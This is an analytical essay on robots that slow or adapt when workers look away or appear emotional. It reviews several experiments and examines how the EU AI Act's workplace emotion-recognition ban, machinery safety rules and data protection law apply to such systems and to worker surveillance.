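Other teams have used different evidence of attention, or none. *Emotional Intelligence for the Decision-Making Process of Trajectories in Collaborative Robotics* (Antonelli, Beomonte Zobel and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that slows down according to the worker's face or hands. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (Tadano, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic wheelchair that looks for people using their phones. *In View or Out of View?* (Fu, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer how much a person can see from how she behaves.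 *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) reports tests of a robot that makes its path obvious to everyone, distracted or not.

| Team | Signal | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonelli and colleagues | Facial expression or hand gesture, from a webcam | Arm slows from 0.2 m/s to 0.1 or 0.07 and keeps farther away | Faces gave the intended level in 26 of 30 cases |
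| Tadano and colleagues | Body posture, from a depth camera | Wheelchair plans a margin of 0.5 m around people who are texting and 0.3 m around others | Better ratings for smoothness and predictability, with no loss of time |
| Fu and colleagues | The person's actions in a computer game | Partner or traffic moves into or out of her estimated view | Being in view helped in cooking but not in driving |
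| Goyal and colleagues | The person's position and movement | Robot shows early on which side it will pass | Distracted walkers and the robot sorted out their paths sooner |

Antonelli and colleagues estimate an operator's "level of attention" from the face and hands. A neutral face counts as normal attention, a happy one as medium and an angry one as low. For hands, the same levels are no hand in view, an open hand and a fist, respectively. The team chose these pairs by thinking about how colleagues behave at work, not by measuring attention. The software could classify a worker who lowers her brows over a stiff screw as angry, and the arm would back away. That might be sensible even though she isn't angry, because someone absorbed in a screw may not notice the arm.

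The test had the same weakness. An experimenter had a friendly chat with ten participants to induce the medium level, and spoke with "pride and irreverence" to induce the low one. The score shows whether the software's output matched the type of conversation, but is little evidence of whether anyone had stopped watching the arm. When it used faces, the software missed the low level in four of the ten people. Three had looked almost neutral and one wore large glasses. For hands, the paper reports an average success rate of 73.3 per cent, but its results for individual participants average 83.3 per cent.

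The software also averages its readings over ten seconds, so that a sneeze doesn't change the arm's path. But at normal speed the arm crosses from one hand-over point to the other in about two seconds, so a worker's expression could change well before the arm's speed did. A missed "low" still left the worker as well protected as with an arm that had no camera, because the arm's highest speed, 0.2 metres per second, was below its limit of 0.243.

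Tadano and colleagues use posture, which is a better signal than gaze. Someone who is texting raises a forearm and bows her head, and a camera can detect this from farther away than it can detect her eyes. An onlooker can also check whether she is using a phone. The team trained a classifier on 243 images, and it correctly classified about 95 per cent of another 61. The paper's text and results table are inconsistent about which of the two test groups was larger. Either way, the classifier mistook about one in 20 distracted people for attentive ones.

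Twelve graduate students then walked towards the wheelchair in a corridor, sometimes while texting. Compared with a simpler version that kept a margin of 0.5 m around everybody, the attention-aware version only ever reduced the margin, and only for people who seemed attentive. Yet it swerved slightly more on average, by 0.36 m compared with 0.31 m. The team credits the wider margin around distracted people, but the simpler version used the same margin for them. The larger swerve and the better ratings therefore need another explanation, which could be chance, given that there were only 12 participants.

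Some people who switched between normal walking and texting found it unclear which way the wheelchair would go when they started texting partway through an encounter. The classifier labels each video frame separately, so its output can change during an encounter.

**Inferred field of view.** The software in Fu and colleagues starts with several possible widths for a person's field of view and updates their probabilities after each of her actions:

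P(width | action) ∝ P(action | width) × P(width)

Suppose the software assigns equal probability to a person having a narrow or a wide field of view, and she walks past an onion she needs. If someone with a narrow view would do that 80 per cent of the time and someone with a wide view 20 per cent, the probability that her view is narrow rises from 50 to 80 per cent. The software then prefers actions that bring the robot into her view or keep it out, depending on the designer's choice. It selects only from actions that the robot's ordinary controller permits, and the controller has to exclude unsafe ones beforehand. A designer of a real robot arm could use the same arrangement so that an error about what the worker sees could not override a safety limit.

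Twelve people played both games with part of the screen hidden. In the kitchen game, they completed an average of 11.75 subtasks when the robot stayed in view and 3.17 when it ignored their view. The game's rules contributed to this difference, because players could go and look for an item only after seeing the robot carry it. In the driving game, the figures imply 14 collisions when other cars kept out of the player's view, 15 when they ignored the player's view and 17 when they moved into it. Those differences are too small to support a conclusion. The kitchen result suggests that the arm's designer could have the gripper move to where the worker is already looking before it does anything unexpected.

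Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. Another 45 did the same while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. These distracted walkers moved at 0.96 metres per second on average, compared with 1.11 for the first group. When the robot moved early and visibly to one side, their path and the robot's were clear of each other 2.35 seconds before the two came closest, compared with 0.81 seconds when it used ordinary collision avoidance. The distracted walkers also changed speed less abruptly beside the robot that moved early, although they did not rate it any better.

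The robot did not detect who was distracted, so it could not get this wrong. It moved at no more than 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking speed, and a faster robot would leave less time for its signals to work. Still, before adding a camera, a designer should compare any attention detector with a robot that signals without one.

### What caution costs

A robot that restricts its motion when a person looks away stays within its ordinary limits, but it can waste a lot of time. Suppose a worker is looking at her own job, and not at the robot arm, for 80 per cent of the arm's path. If the arm halves its speed whenever she looks away, its movements take 80 per cent longer. If it slows only when she is looking away and it is about to enter the space where she is working, and that space accounts for a tenth of the path regardless of where she is looking, the increase is 8 per cent.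 The controller already has the planned path, so the second condition needs no further inference about her.

Besides causing delays, frequent false alarms will soon lead a worker to ignore the beep. In the earlier example of a single shift, more than nine in ten alarms were false. Antonelli and colleagues avoided stops and alarms because these might annoy the operator. They expected the arm's slower, more distant movement to catch her attention instead, and report that it did. But they had no comparison group, and participants didn't know beforehand that the arm would change its path. A worker who has spent a week seeing the arm back away whenever she smiles at a colleague would probably stop paying attention to it.

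She might also come to rely on the arm's extra caution. If the arm usually slows when she turns her back, she has less reason to check where it is, and if the camera fails to see her turn, the arm will pass her at normal speed. The ordinary limits still protect her from serious injury, but she may be less ready for the arm than someone who never had the camera. The experiments were too short to detect this, as each person in the Italian study spent about 12 minutes building boxes under the gaze rule.

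Slowing down or keeping away is not always safer. A wheelchair that gives a texting pedestrian more room in a crowded corridor may have to pass closer to someone else. Tadano and colleagues tested one pedestrian at a time and leave crowds to later work. An arm that stops halfway across a bench may block the worker's way out. A designer therefore has to check what else is nearby for each of these responses.

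### When people learn the rule

People soon notice what makes a robot move. Manzardo and colleagues told participants that the arm might respond to their gaze, but not how, and several said afterwards that they could partly control it with their eyes. The team sees this as an advantage because it gives people a sense of control. But once people know the rule, they can look at the gripper just to make the arm go faster, and looking at it is then weaker evidence that they are watching out for the arm.

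Another Italian experiment shows how quickly this can happen. In *Gaze detection as a social cue to initiate natural human-robot collaboration* (2024), a person and a robot arm each had half of a gearbox and joined the halves. At first, a researcher secretly decided when the arm should come over. In 84 per cent of cases, participants had looked at the arm shortly before it arrived. One participant found the arm slow and "tried looking at it in the hope of making it faster", although gaze had no effect at that stage.

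Ten new participants then used a version in which the arm came over once software had detected them looking at it for more than five consecutive video frames, or about a fifth of a second. Four of them worked this out without being told. The arm set off before those four had finished their half in 43 per cent of cycles, compared with 3 per cent for the other six. A look at the arm was therefore a much less reliable sign of being ready among people who had guessed the rule. Guessing the rule may have led people to look up early, but looking up early may also have helped them guess it, by giving them more chances to see the arm respond.

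The team analysed one participant, who was autistic, separately. This person often looked at the arm before starting a new part, which triggered it an average of 15.5 seconds early. The researchers suspect that the motionless arm looked faulty and that the participant was checking on it. The participant didn't mind and found the work smooth. But a faster or heavier robot could be dangerous if it moved closer when someone checked whether it was working properly.

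The software was also less accurate when volunteers looked wherever they liked (81.6 per cent correct) than when they followed instructions about where to look (94.3 per cent). Most of the additional errors occurred when people were distracted by something on the table and the software classified them as looking at their work. A system that used this software to slow the arm for distracted workers would not have slowed it for these people.

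Workers can also learn how a restricting rule works. If the arm slows whenever a worker looks away, and she is paid by the box, she has a reason to keep glancing at the gripper, whether or not she takes in what it is doing. Under this rule, her glances can at most return the arm to a speed that the standard allows near anyone, attentive or not, but under a relaxing rule they make the arm move faster than that.

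Both rules may also draw her eyes away from the screwdriver. Manzardo and colleagues considered this possibility and found no increase in assembly errors, but their participants had only a few minutes to develop the habit. Researchers could run a trial over several weeks, counting how often workers look at the gripper and occasionally having the arm make a harmless, unexpected movement. If workers looked more often but noticed no more of these movements, the robot would be responding to a habit it had created.

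## What the law allows and whom errors harm

The EU's AI Act bans most attempts to infer emotions at work, but it mostly leaves gaze measurement to rules on machine safety and personal data. European law therefore treats a robot arm that slows when a worker looks angry very differently from one that slows when she looks away, even though both may use the same camera.

### The ban on inferring emotions

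Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the Act has prohibited anyone from selling, installing or using an AI system to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025).

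The Act's recitals, which explain its aims and guide its interpretation, give doubts about the science as a reason for the prohibition. Recital 44 lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues set reliability, specificity and generalisability as conditions for inferring an emotion from a face, along with validity, which the recital does not list. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite Barrett and colleagues' review in a footnote on this point.

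Recital 18 limits what counts as emotion recognition. It covers emotions such as surprise, anger and amusement but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes the mere detection of a plainly visible expression or movement, such as a frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. These limits don't reflect how reliable the inferences are, because a system has to infer pain from a grimace much as it infers anger from a scowl.

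The guidelines interpret "safety reasons" narrowly. The system must protect life or health, not property, and an employer may not use the exception to monitor stress generally. Use of the system must be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and justified by an objective assessment rather than by what the employer wants. That assessment must consider whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same purpose. The employer may not use the data for anything else. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

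### Three robots under the Act

| Robot | Does the workplace ban apply? | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Factory arm that slows when the worker looks away | Probably not | Does "attention" count as an emotion? |
| Factory arm that slows when she "looks angry" | Yes, unless the safety exception covers it | Could anyone show that it is strictly necessary? |
| Home robot that does either | Not in ordinary private use | What if a paid carer works there? |

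The European Commission accepts that a university may track students' eyes during an online exam, because the software infers no emotion. By the same reasoning, a factory may measure the angle between a worker's gaze and the robot's gripper. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a closer example, a car that monitors the driver's face and gaze and can stop if the driver "loses focus", and do not classify it as emotion recognition. But the states they list are drowsiness, falling asleep and sudden illness, which do not include being alert but looking at something else, such as a screw.

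The 2025 guidelines also say that schools may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention. Software that reports an angle is therefore legally safer than software that reports "inattentive". Even if a court treated attention as an emotion, the safety exception would probably cover an arm that slows down, because the guidelines allow employers to measure a lack of concentration where it poses a specific danger, such as around dangerous machines. The exception would be much less likely to cover an arm that speeds up to raise output.

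The ban may also cover robots that predict what a worker will do next. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions from biometric data, and the European Commission reads the ban the same way, although Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Italian arm that came over when someone looked at it arguably inferred an intention to join the parts. This reading, taken literally, would extend a ban prompted by doubts about emotion recognition to many robots that only anticipate a hand-over, so a court might well reject it.

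**Looking angry.** The legal text is much clearer about detecting anger. A maker cannot avoid the ban by saying that the software detects an angry "attitude", and would have to rely on the safety exception. Distance sensors and force limits already protect the worker without reading her face, so the maker would have to show what the anger label adds, which would be hard because a scowl is a poor indicator of anger.

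The maker might instead program the arm to slow whenever the worker's brows come down, without naming an emotion. Recital 18 allows software to detect a frown, but not to use it to infer anger. The recital also lists surprise as an emotion, so a system sold as detecting surprised workers would be inferring an emotion even if it measured only brow height. The law is less clear about a detector that reports only an unusual facial movement, and its status probably depends largely on what the maker says it is for.

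A footnote in the guidelines suggests that, when a company puts a system on the market, the ban can apply if the technology can infer emotions, so even an unused function may matter. A maker who wants only the gaze angles from a toolkit like OpenFace 3.0 would be wise to remove its emotion module.

The ban doesn't cover a robot that reads its owner's mood at home, but the Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk. The European Commission's draft guidelines apply this to a smartwatch that monitors mood, even if only the wearer sees the results. A companion robot that recognised emotions from the face or voice, as UBTECH advertises, would presumably be high-risk too. Slowing down because the owner looks away would not by itself make a robot an emotion recognition system.

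The guidelines define a workplace broadly enough to include other people's premises, which could cover a home where a paid carer works. They place care robots outside the ban because the robots' main purpose isn't to assess staff. Whoever deploys such a robot professionally must still take steps to avoid screening employees and ensure that it doesn't harm them. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a private owner has no such duties and doesn't have to tell guests that the robot is reading their faces.

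### Dates and machine safety

Lawmakers changed several dates in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when a system reads their emotions |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for emotion recognition, originally due in August 2026 |
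| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* points out that telling people about a system doesn't make a banned use lawful. A company that launches a mood-reading home robot before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design.

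The most important change for a factory arm is that machinery no longer has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must cover matters such as risk management, training data, accuracy, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents.

The industrial trade union federation industriAll Europe objects that machinery loses the strongest and most uniform safeguards under the change. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* attributes the change to lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but adds that the result depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.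 The Act's own requirements for such products would not have applied before August 2028, so if the Commission's rules arrive on time, the postponement will have delayed protection more than the move did.

Meanwhile, the general safety requirements for machinery still apply. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A gaze tracker that keeps learning from each worker fits this description. It is less clear whether the description also covers a network that stopped learning before it was sold.

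A component can count as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent injury, or if its failure would endanger people. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example of the first kind, a vision system that slows or stops a robot when someone enters its cell. Failure includes false alarms, missed detections and late responses. Gaze tracking marketed purely as a way to raise output could therefore still be a safety component, because an error could make the arm speed up beside someone who hasn't noticed it.

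The move has left a gap in the wording. For high-risk AI in machinery, the amended Act lists the "only" articles that apply, and the list omits both the ban on inferring emotions and the duty to inform people. Read literally, this could exempt an anger detector from the ban because it is a safety component of a robot arm, which would be strange given that the ban is meant to protect workers. One counter-argument is that the list covers systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, whereas emotion recognition is high-risk in its own right. IBF Solutions likewise writes that machinery AI is exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements only if its link to machinery was the sole reason they applied. A cautious maker would assume that the ban applies.

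Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 does not ban inferring emotions, but it requires private companies to get a written release before they collect scans of face geometry. An employer may make signing that release a condition of the job. In 2024 a US appeals court held in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone, so it may not apply to software that measures only a stranger's brows. The EU AI Act's definition of biometric data does not require that the data be able to identify someone.

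### From safety record to personnel file

To slow a robot arm at the right moments, software has to estimate many times a minute where a worker is looking. If it stores these estimates, her employer has a record of how often she looked up from her work, and software that reads emotions would add a record of her apparent mood.

Delivery drivers have already experienced something similar. In a 2021 article for Vice, *Amazon's AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn't Make*, Lauren Kaori Gurley reported that cameras installed for safety also affected drivers' scores and bonuses. Drivers said the cameras penalised them for looking at a side mirror, which is part of driving safely. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints over its use of software that assessed speakers' emotions in recorded customer service calls. Factories could use robot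 cameras in these ways too, but so far this is not a documented practice.

If an employer relies on the safety exception to the emotion ban, the guidelines forbid using the data to assess performance. Oddly, that restriction doesn't apply if the software only measures gaze and falls outside the ban. Data protection law still limits reuse, and the Act separately classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, but this classification imposes conditions on the use without banning it.

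### Unequal errors

An error rate that looks tolerable on average can harm some workers much more than others. Suppose the arm slows unnecessarily 20 times a shift for one worker and 200 times for another, because the software misclassifies her naturally large eyes as a sign of fear. If each slowdown delays the work by five seconds, the second worker loses an extra 15 minutes a shift, or about six boxes at the normal pace in the Italian experiment. A manager who sees only the totals may conclude that she is slow, and if she is paid by the box, she also earns less.

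Race can affect these errors. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial programs. Both attributed more negative emotions to Black players than to white players, and one rated Black players as angrier even when both groups smiled equally. The programs are old and the study involved no robots, but a robot arm that used similar software to back away from angry workers would back away from Black workers more often. Colleagues might notice, and the worker could find it humiliating even if it caused no delay.

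Missed reactions harm different people. A worker whose face barely moves gets less extra caution from the robot than her colleagues do. She loses little if the system only slows the arm, but if a calm face lets the arm go faster, she is in more danger than they are.

### Blame for looking away

A stored record of gaze can also shift responsibility for an accident onto the person who was looking elsewhere. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. A camera inside the car had filmed its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, repeatedly looking down. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Uber faced no criminal charges, although the National Transportation Safety Board found that the company's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators had contributed to the crash.

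The recording probably showed accurately where Vasquez was looking, and her job was to watch the road. A worker beside a robot arm usually has to look at something else to do her work. A record of her gaze wouldn't show what she had noticed, but after an injury, her employer could still use it to point out that she looked at a screw for half a second, or to argue that she was looking straight at the arm and should have moved.

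She has a better argument under machine safety rules. *Adaptivity in human-robot-interaction* (Ferraro, Di Donato and colleagues, 2023) points out that the standard ISO 12100 lists behaviour caused by a lack of concentration among the foreseeable misuses that manufacturers must consider. If manufacturers have to expect people to look away, a worker who does so has not defeated an otherwise safe design.

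### What a wider ban would cost

Ferraro and colleagues, who work at INAIL, Italy's public insurer for workplace accidents, make the strongest case for watching workers more closely. They argue that knowing a worker's position and the limits on force is not enough, because stress and fatigue can make people move suddenly into a robot's path. A robot that adapted to workers' mental state could therefore prevent some contacts. But they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure mental workload beside a robot. Their argument supports researching such measures more than using an anger detector now.

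The case for slowing a robot arm when someone has looked away for several seconds is stronger. A ban on all such sensing would remove that protection, along with warnings for drowsy drivers and any system that stops a care robot when a patient who cannot speak grimaces in pain. Amazon told Vice that accidents fell by 48 per cent during a pilot of its van cameras, but this is the company's own figure, and the system did much more than track gaze. No comparable figure exists for robots that slow when people look away. The benefit is plausible enough to justify trials, but too uncertain to justify keeping a permanent record of where people look.

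### Local processing and deletion

EU Regulation 2019/2144 already requires drowsiness and distraction warning systems in cars to process data in a closed loop, keep it from third parties and delete it immediately after processing. A robot could do the same by analysing each image on its own computer, sending the controller only an instruction to slow down, and erasing everything else. For emotion recognition under the safety exception, the European Commission also suggests obtaining a written expert opinion on the specific use before it begins.

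Deleting the images doesn't remove every record of when a worker looked away. Industrial robots commonly log their own speed, and if the arm slows only when she looks away, anyone reading the log can tell when she did. To prevent this, the maker would have to log these slowdowns without distinguishing them from others, or keep supervisors from seeing them. Processing the images locally also doesn't correct wrong inferences, such as mistaking large eyes for fear.

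Immediate deletion can also hide errors. Without recordings, investigators cannot check whether the software missed a worker's reaction before an injury, and nobody can tell whether the arm slows more often for some groups than for others. To compare groups, a maker also needs sensitive information, such as ethnic origin or disability. The European Union now allows developers to process such information to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, including deleting it once the bias is corrected. The word "only" in the rules for machinery makes it uncertain whether makers of robot arms can rely on this permission. They could instead test the software on paid volunteers who agree to be recorded, then publish the error rates for each group, so that the workers beside the arm would not have to supply the data.
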